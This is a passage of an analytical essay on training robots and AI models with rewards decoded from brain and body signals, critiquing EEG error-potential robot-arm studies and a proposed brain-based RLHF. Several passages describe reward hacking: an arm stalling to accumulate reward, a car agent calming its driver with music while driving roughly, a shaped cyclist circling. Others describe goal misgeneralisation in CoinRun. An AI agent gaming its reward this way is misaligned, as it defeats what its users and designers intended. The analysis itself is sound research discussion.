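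This is the best evidence so far that a passive BCI can detect "good" and "bad" separately from "towards" and "away", but there are two reasons for caution. First, the signal's medial prefrontal location doesn't prove that it reflects valence. *Asymmetric coding of reward prediction errors in human insula* found that the largest group of sites in the insula and upper medial prefrontal cortex responded to the salience of prediction errors, while sites that followed signed value were rare. Second, jumps in the same direction changed meaning only when the instruction changed, and participants completed one condition before starting the other. Unless the team balanced the directions, tiredness or a drying electrode could have helped the valence classifier. The team did find that the contributing brain sources depended on which instruction participants received first, though reaction times and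 averaged EEG responses did not show this effect.

Even a perfect valence classifier would have detected only how people judged the jumps against a goal the experimenters had assigned. A chess commentator can call a move bad for White without wanting White to win. According to DFG's summary, the project decoded people's subjective value judgements without their awareness, which is fair if "value" means value for the task. Researchers can get closer to a preference by letting people pick the target, as in a spelling experiment described in the 2022 abstract, because someone who has chosen a letter wants the cursor to reach it, at least during the experiment.

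### The experimenter's definition of error

The decoder depends on a definition of error that somebody supplied before training. Write S for the signal and L for the label attached to each training example. The decoder learns to estimate

p = P(L = error | S)

and the engineer would like to know P(she disapproves | S). In the cursor experiment, L came from the angle of each jump, and Zander and colleagues then interpreted the output as the participants' "directional preferences". The two probabilities coincide only if the participant disapproves of the events that the experimenter calls errors.

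If a participant occasionally disagrees with the training labels, say one time in ten and in no particular pattern, the decoder still learns to distinguish her approval from her disapproval, given enough examples. Her brain responses follow her own judgement, so the wrong labels act as noise. The decoder may even agree with her more often than the labels do.

Systematic disagreement is much worse, as with the woman who preferred the opposite corner throughout the calibration. Her decoder's measured accuracy could still be excellent, because the test examples are labeled the same way as the training examples.

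Having participants label the events themselves would bring the decoder's output closer to their own evaluations, but the decoder would then be predicting how they would label an event if asked.

### Wanting, liking and choosing

Even if the labels are the participant's own and the decoder correctly detects that an event struck her as good, she might still choose against it. *A pediatric near-infrared spectroscopy brain-computer interface*, a study of a system that detects emotional valence in children, gives the example of a person who avoids the pleasant smell of freshly baked cookies because she wants to lose weight. Anger, conversely, feels bad but can drive a person towards its object. The researchers had hoped to use differences between left and right frontal activity to classify emotions, but these differences did not help. One explanation they discuss is that such activity follows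 approach and withdrawal rather than pleasantness.

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the 1990s that even the simplest reward has separable parts. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting something, which rats show by licking their lips at a sweet taste. "Wanting" is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on behaviour, and it depends heavily on dopamine. Rats that have lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant regions will not fetch food, yet they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths. Conversely, amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain, makes rats work harder for sugar when they encounter a cue for it, without any sign that they enjoy it more.

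Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from a considered desire. In their account of addiction, repeated drug use makes the "wanting" system oversensitive, so cues for the drug trigger increasingly strong "wanting" while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

A brain signal associated with reward could therefore reflect pull or pleasure, and neither is enough to tell what the person would choose. The signal could also reflect salience. In *Sex differences in the human reward system*, 44 people played for money in a scanner. Activity in the nucleus accumbens differed much more sharply between stimuli of high and low salience than between wins and losses, although both differences were reliable. In *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, activity in the striatum, the larger structure to which the nucleus accumbens belongs,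 followed salience and showed no reliable effect of value. That study had only 18 participants and may have missed a weak effect. Even if it did, a designer who treats activity in this region as a direct measure of what someone values is assuming too much.

### The smoker and the route home

Consider a woman who is trying to quit smoking. An assistant chooses her walking route home and learns both from her ratings and from a decoder of her brain activity. One route passes the kiosk where she used to buy cigarettes, and her brain responds strongly to it. She has told the assistant that she prefers the other route. It scores each route as

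score = r + αb

where r is her rating, b is the decoded brain response, and α is the weight of the brain signal.

| Route | Rating r | Brain response b | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 1 | Score, α = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the kiosk | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.10 | −0.25 |
| Around it | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The two routes tie when α is 0.75. Above that, the assistant walks her past the kiosk every evening.

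Her brain may be responding only because a familiar sight caught her attention, or because the temptation alarmed her. But suppose the response is craving and the decoder has measured it correctly. Then she does want a cigarette, so in one sense the assistant is giving her what she wants.

The distinction needed here comes from Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). People have first-order desires, such as the desire to smoke, and second-order desires about which desires to have. Frankfurt paid most attention to second-order volitions, in which a person wants a certain desire to be the one that moves her to act. A person can want to have a desire without wanting it to move her to act. One of his examples is a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug to understand his patients, but does not want the craving to make him take it.

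Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug, also wants to stay off it, and sides with the second desire. When he gives in to the craving, he acts against his will, although the craving is his own. Another addict has the same craving and is glad of it. The woman resembles the unwilling addict, and her colleague who smokes contentedly resembles the willing one. Their brains might respond to the kiosk in the same way. A better decoder for craving would not tell them apart, because they differ in their attitude to the craving. A second decoder, for effort or self-control, might reveal that she is in conflict, but it would not show which desire she sides with. People also exert self-control to get through things they are merely squeamish about.

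Philosophers have questioned why a second-order desire should have more authority. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that it is just one more desire, and that one can ask whether the person endorses it in turn. He proposed looking instead at what she judges worth doing. Reflection also sometimes seems to be the worse guide. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but finds that he can't do it. Many readers think his sympathy for Jim, which he disowns, does him more credit than his judgement.

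Such cases are a good reason not to assume that every reflective statement expresses a person's true self. But they don't justify what the assistant does. Huck felt both pulls and acted on one of them, which the woman can't do if the assistant weighs her craving against her rating before she sets out.

The same signal could also help her. With α at −0.5, the assistant steers her away from whatever triggers the craving, which may be just what someone trying to quit needs. Her colleague would find it annoying and paternalistic. The right sign for α therefore depends on whether the user endorses the craving, and asking the user is the easiest way to find out.

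### The case against asking

People who want to use brain signals can reply that answers to questions have serious faults too. A click on "I prefer this one" is also only a signal, and it may reflect haste, a misreading, a wish to look consistent, or a guess at what the researcher hopes to hear. The woman might rate the two routes according to what she thinks her doctor would approve of. Raters get tired, and rating interrupts what they were doing. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, even if each answer runs to several pages and the rater liked the first half of one and the second half of the other. By contrast, a brain response arrives within a second, takes no effort, and is hard to fake.

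Donoso's *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bases a research programme for foundation models on this argument. These are the large models, trained on broad data, that underlie today's chatbots. Developers commonly tune them by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is then trained to give answers with high predicted ratings. Donoso argues that everything people write, say or click reflects only a narrow part of what happens in their brains. He proposes recording raters' brains while they evaluate answers, which he calls "reinforcement learning from human brain", or RLHB.

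The signals would come mainly from regions involved in valuation. Donoso lists the ventral striatum (for expected reward), the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex (for value and confidence), the amygdala (for emotional salience) and the insula (for affect and bodily state). Eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and activity in the facial muscles could supplement them. In the version that Donoso writes out, training maximises

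J = E[ r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

Here x is the user's request, y is the model's answer, and r is the reward model's score. B is a number derived from the brain's valuation signal, and α is its weight. The last term penalises the policy π for drifting too far from the reference model π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first two terms have the same form as the score for the smoker's routes.

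During training, the model produces many answers that no rater has seen, so Donoso expects B to come partly from another model that predicts how a brain would have responded. This prediction is a further inference, and training can favour answers for which it is too high.

Donoso offers mostly indirect evidence:

- Brain imaging studies link the listed regions to value, confidence, effort and other components of evaluation.
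- EEG error signals have guided robots, among them the gesture-controlled robot of Kim, Kirchner and colleagues.
- Brain data from as few as six or eight people has improved models that process language or sound.
- In an experiment that Donoso cites as possible direct support, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used EEG to align a language model's outputs with people's preferences in image generation.

RLHB has not been tested. Donoso describes the paper as theoretical and says that nobody knows how much brain data the method would need, or how readily a model would overfit to a handful of raters. It is also unclear whether the signals mean the same thing in different people. Donoso acknowledges that activity in a brain region is an uncertain guide to the mental process behind it, and the findings on the striatum show why.

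Donoso points out that adding EEG to an ordinary rating session would cost little. But by his own comparison, EEG covers only the cortex, and with low spatial resolution, so it can't directly record the ventral striatum or the amygdala. Brain scanners can record these regions, but they are expensive and the rater has to lie still. In a recent EEG experiment, *Reward expectation yields distinct effects on sensory processing and decision making*, the neural measures did not distinguish gains from losses, and the paper gives EEG's poor spatial resolution as one possible reason. Donoso hopes software will learn to predict scanner data from EEG, which would add another estimate between the person and the model.

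Some valuation processes are automatic and need no intention, which Donoso considers an advantage because it gives them "a degree of objectivity and immediacy". For the smoker, this is a problem, because her brain responds strongly to cigarettes however she regards that response. With a rating, she can express a view about her own reactions, such as "I enjoyed that, and please don't show it to me again", and she can withhold, correct or explain the rating. Donoso expects training on groups to tolerate noisy signals better than devices for individuals do, which is plausible. But averaging over smokers doesn't show whether they endorse their reactions, because the average preserves the strong response to cigarettes that they share and loses the differences in how they regard it.

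His suggestion to weight ratings by signals of confidence looks more promising. If a rater's brain activity indicates that she was guessing, her rating counts for less. This assumes much less than treating brain activity as a preference, because the signal only has to show how sure she was, and her rating still supplies the preference. Researchers could test the bolder idea, that brain activity itself expresses a preference, by training one model on ratings and another on ratings plus brain signals. They could then compare the two by a standard that neither was trained on, such as whether people are still glad a week later to have received the answers.

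### Calm as a reward

The rest of the body offers signals that are easier to record than those of the brain, and at least one well-known experiment has turned them into a reward. In *Visceral Machines* (2019), Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor recorded the pulse of people driving a car in a simulator. When a driver becomes tense, the nervous system narrows the blood vessels in her fingers, and the pulse wave at the fingertip shrinks. A neural network learned to predict the size of this wave from the view ahead of the car. A driving agent then trained on a combined reward,

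r = λr₁ + (1 − λ)r₂

where r₁ is the reward for the driving task, r₂ is the predicted pulse response, with calm counting as good, and λ sets the balance. The agent learned faster than one trained on the task reward alone and had fewer collisions while learning. Nobody wore a sensor during its training. It consulted a model of how human bodies react to the road.

The pulse signal helps because tension rises before a crash. The agent receives a collision penalty only after it hits the wall, whereas the predicted pulse can signal danger before then. But McDuff and Kapoor did not need the pulse to learn that drivers dislike crashing. They could treat tension as bad because nearly everyone would agree that it is bad on this task.

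In other situations, people often don't want lower arousal. A driver's pulse wave shrinks when she takes a bend fast, whether she is frightened or delighted. A passenger on the way to hospital may accept a tense ride to get there sooner. Very low arousal can mean that the driver is falling asleep. If λ were 0, the agent would be rewarded only for predicted calm, and it might earn the most reward by parking on an empty street.

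Steinert and Friedrich (2019), in *Wired Emotions*, discuss the wider class of affective BCIs, which detect, influence or stimulate emotions and moods. One of their examples is Neurocam, a wearable camera that takes a picture whenever it detects that its wearer is emotionally engaged. They worry that such devices act on an emotion before the person has considered whether it is worth acting on, and they regard that reflection as an essential part of being a moral agent. The camera does little harm, since the wearer can delete the picture later. The harm is greater for the woman walking home past the kiosk, because she is already standing in front of the cigarettes by the time she reflects.

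Affective BCIs can also change the state they measure. Steinert and Friedrich describe a system by Daly and colleagues that detects a person's emotional state and plays music to shift it, for example from excited to calm. If the agent in the car also controlled the stereo and its reward came from the driver's actual pulse, it could earn that reward by driving more gently or by playing soothing music while driving roughly. Steinert and Friedrich suggest considering a veto for users of affective BCIs, and they want users to understand at least what the system does and why. The driver would need both, because she can't object to being calmed this way unless she knows why the music is playing.

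## What objective the agent learns

A woman can want the robot arm to keep clear of the bottles, react every time it comes too close, and still end up with an arm that brushes past them. Her preference reaches the arm only by way of a decoder, a reward formula and a course of training, and at each stage something else can take its place. It helps to keep four things apart:

| | In the robot-arm case | How to find out |
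|---|---|---|
| Preference | She wants ten centimetres of clearance around every bottle | Ask her, or let her choose between paths |
| Decoded signal | p, the estimated probability that she perceived an error | Read the decoder's output |
| Total reward | The task reward combined with the weighted signal | Read the code |
| Learned objective | What the trained arm's behaviour pursues, perhaps distance from anything green | Change the surroundings and watch the arm |

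The designers can print out the decoded signal and the total reward, but they have to infer the person's preference from what she says and chooses. They also have to infer the learned objective from what the arm does, preferably in surroundings where it hasn't trained.

### Misspecified rewards, hacked rewards and misgeneralised goals

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward as misspecified when it does not preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outcomes. The definition is meant for large AI models, but it fits a robot arm equally well. Doubling every reward does no harm because the order stays the same, but ranking a near miss above a wide detour does harm if the person ranks them the other way round. The error can be in the decoded signal or in the formula that combines it with the task reward. Wang and colleagues also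 point out that a reward compresses many qualities into one number, so quite different behaviours can get the same score. For example, a near miss and a can set down crookedly might both give p = 0.6.

Qualities that the reward doesn't measure tend to suffer. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove this for an agent that divides a limited budget of effort among several qualities. The designer gives each quality a weight w, but the agent acts on a different weight:

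- λr + (1 − λ)w for a quality that the evaluation measures,
- (1 − λ)w for a quality that it doesn't.

Here r is the quality's weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent. Suppose an arm can put effort into avoiding the bottles, which people react to, or into setting the can down gently, which they don't notice. Both matter equally to the designer, so w is 1 for each, but r is 1 for the bottles and 0 for the gentle landing. With λ at 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80 per cent of its effort into the bottles and 20 per cent into the landing, while the designer wanted an even split. Wang and Huang call such distortion inevitable, but it need not be large. In this example the designer loses about 5 per cent of the attainable value.

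In reward hacking, the agent raises its reward in ways that make the outcome worse by the true objective. The car that soothed its driver with music while driving roughly would be one case, and a robot arm that stands still instead of delivering a can would be another. Suppose a person watches the arm live, and the reward for each step is the task reward plus α(0.5 − p). A motionless arm seldom looks like a mistake, so say p is 0.3 while it stands still. If α is 0.3, each step of standing still adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, standing still forever gives a total discounted reward of 0.06/(1 − 0.99) = 6. If delivering the can gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the arm gets more reward by never delivering it. If the episode continues after the delivery, the arm can collect both rewards, and most of the incentive to stall disappears.

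An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its reward was correct throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in unfamiliar surroundings but pursue the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward was for getting the coin, but running to the end had earned the same reward on every training level. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a similar case in which an agent that had learned to open boxes with keys kept collecting keys after most of them had become useless.

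*CoinRun* (2023) defines goal misgeneralisation formally. Let R be the true reward and R′ some other reward. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent behaves like a maximiser of R′ in both the training environments and the new ones, while a maximiser of R would behave the same way only in the training environments. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), this requires either too little variety in training or a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but not later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal, so an arm that merely drops the can in a new room does not qualify.

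Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and near relatives of reward hacking. For an agent that learns from brain signals, the two are worth separating because they need different fixes. Suppose the trained arm brushes past a bottle in the woman's kitchen. She may not mind. If she does mind but the decoder misses her reaction, a better decoder would help. If the decoder detects her reaction but α is so small that the shorter path still earns more reward, somebody has to raise α. The reward may also have been right at every step, but the arm learned to keep to the right because all the training bottles stood on the left. In that case, neither a better decoder nor a larger α would have changed much, and the designers needed to vary the bottles' positions during training.

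### The weight of the brain signal

The Korean robot-arm studies varied how much the brain signal counted. In their November 2025 paper, Kim, Shin and Jang trained a simulated arm with seven joints to carry an object past obstacles to a goal. The total reward was again the task reward plus α(0.5 − p), and each arm trained for 250,000 steps.

| α | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No brain signal | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
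| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

Kim, Shin and Jang conclude that small to moderate weights speed up learning and reduce collisions. Their data don't support the claim about collisions, which rose at weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and fell only slightly at 0.3.

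The success rates look better, but they vary widely. If the figures after the ± are standard deviations, the arm must have succeeded nearly always in some evaluations and almost never in others, because 0.45 is close to 0.48, the largest possible standard deviation for a rate with a mean of 0.37. The reliability of the averages depends on the number of separate training runs, which the paper does not give for this table. With five runs per row, the difference between 0.22 and 0.37 would be about half its standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. With 60 runs (five for each of twelve people's recordings), it would be about two standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of a real difference.

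Kim's 2025 master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, reports an earlier version of the work. It compares three rewards: a sparse one based on success and collisions, the same reward with the brain signal added, and a dense one based on success, collisions and how close the arm stayed to an ideal path. In the last third of training, the success rates were 0.00 with the sparse reward, 0.39 ± 0.39 with the brain signal and 0.54 ± 0.45 with the dense reward. The July 2025 paper by Kim, Shin and Lee contains the same table, so the two count as one experiment.

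That experiment favoured a much heavier weight. Of the three that Kim tried, 0.7 gave the highest return, meaning the highest total reward per episode in the evaluation. Before anyone reads a lesson about human feedback into this, the two set-ups need comparing:

| | Kim, thesis | Kim, Shin and Jang, November |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the brain signal | 1 − p | 0.5 − p |
| Training steps | 150,000 | 250,000 |
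| Success with the sparse reward | 0.00 (last third) | 0.22 |
| Weights tried | 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Best weight | 0.7, by return | 0.3, by return and success |

The difference in formula is probably not the important one, though it is the most visible. The thesis uses 1 − p, which equals (0.5 − p) + 0.5, so it only adds a constant to the reward at each step. Kim's episodes apparently all lasted 1,000 steps, so the constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it may have affected how the arm explored. The thesis also doesn't show exactly how the weighted signal and the task reward combine, so 0.7 there may not mean what it would mean in the November formula.

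Training time is a more likely explanation. In the November experiment, arms with weights of 0.4 and above improved early, then stalled or got worse in the middle and late parts of training. The thesis runs were only 60 per cent as long, so they may have ended before any decline began. The thesis task also seems to have been harder to learn, since the arm learned nothing from the sparse reward alone, and a noisy signal can do little to lower the performance of an arm that never succeeds.

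The published numbers are not enough to settle any of this. Only the weights 0.1 and 0.4 appear in both experiments, and 0.4 gave better returns than 0.1 in the thesis but a lower success rate in November. The best weight seems to depend on the task, the length of training and chance, so it is little guide to how much a person's reactions should count.

### Recordings of people watching something else

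Both experiments replayed existing EEG of people watching a real robot turn its head towards a target or away from it. The recordings came from *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018). Ehrlich and Cheng recorded 13 people and analysed 11, although the Korean papers report 12. The robot erred at random, in 20 per cent of trials in half of the blocks and in 50 per cent in the others.

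A detail of this procedure matters for the decoder. About a third of a second after the head started to turn, a green or red frame appeared around the target to show whether the turn had been right. The Korean team cut out two seconds of EEG around each event, which is long enough to include the brain's response to the frame. Their decoder could therefore have learned to recognise a red frame as much as a wrong turn. That might help to explain why it did so well. Ehrlich and Cheng reached 69 per cent accuracy on the robot recordings with decoders calibrated for each person. Kim reports 70 to 90 per cent for most people, with decoders trained on everybody else. (Another possible explanation is that correct turns were more common. A decoder that always answered "no error" would have been right about 67 per cent of the time.)

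To use these recordings as feedback on an arm, the researchers had to decide which recording went with which movement. Kim describes a buffer that fed "time-aligned" stretches of EEG to the decoder, and Kim, Shin and Jang write that the stretches were "streamed sequentially". Neither they nor Kim state a rule for matching a recording of an error to a bad movement of the arm. Each person had contributed 500 trials, so an arm that received a verdict at each of 150,000 steps would have gone through them 300 times. (A live viewer who needed a separate two-second window for every step would have had to watch for 83 hours.)

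The software may have checked each movement against some standard, such as closeness to the ideal path, and then played a matching recording of an error or a correct turn. The brain signal would then be a noisy copy of that standard. The thesis results fit this explanation quite well, because a noisy copy of the dense reward should work better than the sparse reward and worse than the dense one, as the brain signal did. The other possibility is that the software played the recordings in their original order, whatever the arm was doing. In that case p was unrelated to the quality of a movement, and any improvement must have come from chance or from side effects on exploration.

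A control with a random signal would tell the two apart. The researchers could shuffle the decoder's outputs among the steps and train the arm again. Shuffling keeps the outputs' average and spread but removes any link to what the arm did. If the shuffled signal helped just as much, the benefit did not come from anyone's evaluation of the arm. None of the three documents reports such a control, though the NEURO-LOOP group did add noise to its decoder's output and found that the benefit shrank.

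The participants' task was to get the robot's head to face a target. They saw no bottles, so they can't have conveyed a preference about them. Kim remarks that people typically prefer a path with some clearance, even if it is longer. That is probably true, but in this experiment it was the researcher's assumption. If the software matched recordings to movements, the preference in the reward was that of whoever wrote the matching rule; otherwise, the neural part of the reward reflected no preference.

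The evaluation doesn't change this. The researchers defined the ideal path in advance, yet Kim takes the arm's small deviation from it (0.45, against 0.52 with the sparse reward) as a sign of "human-aligned trajectories". Kim also attributes the arm's less direct paths, compared with those of the arm trained on the dense reward, to following implicit preferences rather than minimising distance. But the arm trained on the sparse reward took about equally indirect paths (an efficiency of 0.60, against 0.59) without using brain signals.

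*Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (Vukelić, Bui and colleagues, 2023) came closer to learning from a viewer's judgement. Participants watched a simulated arm move a block towards a target. A search algorithm computed the shortest safe path, and a green arrow showed the participant which move was correct. In the training experiment, three people gave feedback through EEG and three others by pressing keys. The EEG feedback sped up learning, with results comparable to those from key presses, though the comparison is weak with only three people in each group. The signals were reactions to the arm's moves, but the algorithm determined which moves were correct, even if a participant would have preferred a wider detour.

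Kim, Kirchner and colleagues noted in 2017 that most earlier studies had fixed the right answer in advance and shown it to the participant, although in one recent experiment the participant only needed to know where the target was. Success in these experiments therefore shows how well people can pass on a standard they were given. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a mini-review, found 13 studies that used ErrPs with robots, all in laboratories.

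### When the signal outweighs the task

Assume from here on that each reaction really does belong to the movement that provoked it. The weight can still turn a helpful signal into a harmful one. An arm has a choice between two actions. Action A is good but surprising. It earns a task reward of 0.2, and because a person's brain may respond to surprise as well as to mistakes, the decoder returns p = 0.7. Action B is poor but familiar, with a task reward of 0 and p = 0.3. In the November formula, their total rewards are

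A: 0.2 + α(0.5 − 0.7) = 0.2 − 0.2α

B: 0 + α(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.2α

With α at 0.3, A earns 0.14 and B earns 0.06. At 0.5 both earn 0.10. Above that B wins, and at 0.7 the figures are 0.06 for A and 0.14 for B. In general, the poorer action overtakes the better one when α exceeds the difference in task reward divided by the difference in p, here 0.2/0.4. The thesis formula gives the same threshold, since the added constant is the same for both actions. (That the threshold equals the weight at which the November arm did worst is a coincidence of the numbers chosen here. In a real task each action also affects what the arm can earn later.)

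An inaccurate decoder doesn't necessarily make this worse. If its errors in p are random, as often upwards as downwards, and unrelated to the movement, the average reward for each action doesn't change. The agent just needs more trials to learn that average.

Suppose instead that the decoder gives the opposite answer in a fraction ε of cases, whatever the movement. The average p then moves towards the middle:

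p′ = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5)

With ε at 0.2, the values 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.62 and 0.38. The difference shrinks from 0.40 to 0.24, but the order stays the same until ε reaches 0.5, where no information is left. In this example the noise makes the agent less likely to choose the wrong action, because B now needs a weight above 0.83 to be chosen. When the signal is right, the same noise would make it less useful.

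Errors of mainly one kind do no more damage, as long as they affect all movements equally. Ehrlich and Cheng calibrated decoders on people watching a cursor and then applied them to the same people watching the robot. These decoders caught only 34.9 per cent of the robot's errors and correctly passed 86.4 per cent of its good turns. If the person perceives an error in a share q of cases, such a decoder reports one in a share

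0.136 + (0.349 − 0.136)q

which still rises with q, though only about a fifth as steeply as it should.

The main danger is a decoder whose error rates differ between kinds of movement. Suppose it handles sideways movements as well as Ehrlich and Cheng's decoders handled the robot after calibration on the robot (66.1 per cent of errors caught, 70.6 per cent of correct turns passed), and vertical movements as badly as those calibrated on the cursor did. If the viewer objects to 10 per cent of the sideways movements and 90 per cent of the vertical ones, the decoder reports errors in 33 per cent of each, and her very strong preference disappears from its output. A slightly larger bias would make the vertical movements appear preferable, and more data would only make the agent more confident in that wrong answer.

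Training makes such biases worse than they look in a table of accuracies. The agent tries many movements and repeats those that earn the most reward, including some whose faults the decoder misses. A decoder that is accurate on average over the calibration data may therefore be much less accurate on the movements the agent comes to make. Ehrlich and Cheng advise against using a decoder on a new task without recalibration, and an agent that keeps changing its behaviour is in effect always giving its decoder a new task.

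### Faster learning or a different goal

Kim, Shin and Jang describe their method as reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise be rewarded only for success. A well-known hazard of shaping is that the agent can collect the added rewards without reaching its goal. In the 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards its destination. It learned to ride in circles, because it was rewarded whenever it approached the destination and was not penalized when it moved away.

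Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 how to avoid this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher the closer the arm is to the goal. When the arm moves from s to s′, add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole episode, these additions cancel almost completely. The potential of each state along the way enters once with a plus, when the arm arrives, and once with a minus, when it leaves:

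F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends, the potential of the final state must be zero. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't influence. It changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. For a cyclist who rides in a circle, the added rewards and penalties cancel out.

Rewards from brain signals generally lack this guarantee, because nothing makes them cancel. If the arm swings left and back, and the person finds neither swing objectionable, with p at 0.3 for both, each swing earns 0.2α. The arm can keep collecting this reward by swinging until the episode ends. The value of p also depends on things outside the arm's state, such as what the person expected and how tired they are, so the same movement between the same two positions can earn different rewards on different days.

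Designers could restore the guarantee by using her reactions to estimate how good each state looks to her, taking that estimate as Φ, and rewarding only the differences in Φ between successive states. Her brain signals would then help the arm learn faster but could not change which policy is best.

But potential-based shaping would also remove most of her say. The task reward in these experiments penalises collisions but not near misses. If she wants the arm to stay ten centimetres from every bottle, the best policy has to change, which this shaping prevents. Her signal would help the arm reach the designers' goal sooner. To give her any say over the goal itself, the designers have to let her signal change the best policy, and no formula can do that without also letting the decoder's errors change it.

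Vukelić and colleagues chose the safer side of this trade-off by adapting a method of Akinola and colleagues. The system first learns from the person's feedback which moves she seems to approve of, then uses these moves to guide the agent's early exploration. The agent learns its final policy from the task reward alone, so the feedback doesn't change what counts as success, although it can still affect the result if training stops early or the agent gets stuck.

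Kim suggests nearly the opposite for future work, which is to start with a low weight on the brain signal and raise it during training to emphasise human preferences. The signal would then have the most influence over the agent's final behaviour. This would make sense if the decoder had already been shown to work for that person and task. But when the signal comes from replayed recordings of head turns, a heavier weight would not bring the arm's behaviour any closer to what anyone wants done with the bottles.

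### "Its own objective"

Saying that a trained agent has come to pursue its own objective often doesn't help explain why it did something nobody wanted. An arm that picks action B because α is 0.6 is doing what the total reward favours, and anyone can find the cause in the formula. Calling this the arm's own objective only draws attention away from the person who set α.

The phrase can also be logically empty, because any behaviour maximises some reward, such as one that gives 1 for exactly that behaviour and 0 for everything else. The formal definition in *CoinRun* requires only that some suitable R′ exists. Taken literally, it would cover an arm that works perfectly in the laboratory and freezes in every other room, because one could say the arm's objective is to freeze there. The capability condition in *Goal Misgeneralization* is needed to exclude such cases. The researchers who ran the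 original experiments also tested for goal-directedness with a framework called Agents and Devices, which compares the explanation that a system pursues a goal with the explanation that it responds to inputs by fixed rules.

Wang and Huang take a less strict view, that an agent need not literally maximise anything provided it behaves as if it did. They justify this by citing standard practice in economics. Their claim can still be tested. Economists check whether a shopper's choices are consistent when prices and budgets change, and Wang and Huang propose checking an agent's division of effort in the same way. An agent that failed the test would have no stable objective, whether its own or someone else's.

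The phrase has a definite meaning for a robot arm if the reward ranked the arm's behaviour correctly throughout training, the arm is still competent in new surroundings, and a single objective, stated before the test, predicts what it will do there, even when it has to use different means. For the arm that trained with all the bottles on the left, the hypothesis is that it learned to keep to the right. An experimenter moves the bottles to the right, and the arm passes close to them. She then puts a box in its usual path. An arm with only a habit would bump into the box, whereas one that squeezes round it and returns to the right-hand side, with the whole left side free, is behaving as though being on the right were its goal.

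The designers should have varied the position of the bottles, and that may matter for who is to blame. One could therefore call "keep to the right" a result of their badly specified training and not the arm's own objective. But it is the arm's own in the limited sense that it came out of training and was not what the user wanted, what the labels recorded or what the reward was given for. Correcting the reward would not have removed it, because the reward contained no error. Calling the objective the arm's own in this sense doesn't imply that the arm wants anything.

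Goal misgeneralisation is not a plausible explanation for the Korean arm's failures, because the arm failed in much the same surroundings as it had trained in, and even at the best weight it succeeded in little more than a third of attempts. With the weight α at 0.5, it succeeded least often and had the fewest collisions on average. Kim, Shin and Jang suggest that this heavy weight made it overly cautious. If so, it should have earned a high total reward while delivering few cans, and the fault would lie in the reward. If it earned little reward of any kind, it had failed to learn. Either is possible, because the paper reports a reduced return at this weight but doesn't specify whether the return includes the neural part of the reward.

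An experiment that could find such a goal would need a competent arm and at least two people who watch it live, one who likes it to stay well clear of the bottles and one who doesn't mind it passing close. Each would train her own arm with the bottles always on the left, and then the experimenters would move the bottles to the right. If each arm still kept the distance its viewer liked, it would have learned her preference. If both arms kept to the right and hit the bottles, the training would have lost the difference between the two viewers' preferences, even though every reward had been correct.

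## How user and agent change each other

The experiment with two viewers works only if each viewer reacts to her robot arm the same way on the last day as on the first. That is unlikely over weeks, because a person who works beside a robot arm learns what it tends to do. A movement that startled her on Monday may hardly register on Friday. The arm learns from these reactions throughout, so its own behaviour keeps changing the feedback it gets.

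In co-adaptation, the user learns to use the system while the system learns from the user. Each learner is part of the other's environment. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the environment's rules stay the same, so an action will earn the same average reward tomorrow as it did yesterday. A user who is learning breaks that assumption, and faces the same difficulty when practising with a decoder that keeps changing. In 2020, Serafeim Perdikis and José Millán called brain-machine interfaces "a tale of two learners". An agent that trains on brain reactions can add a third learner, because its decoder and its policy may both be learning.

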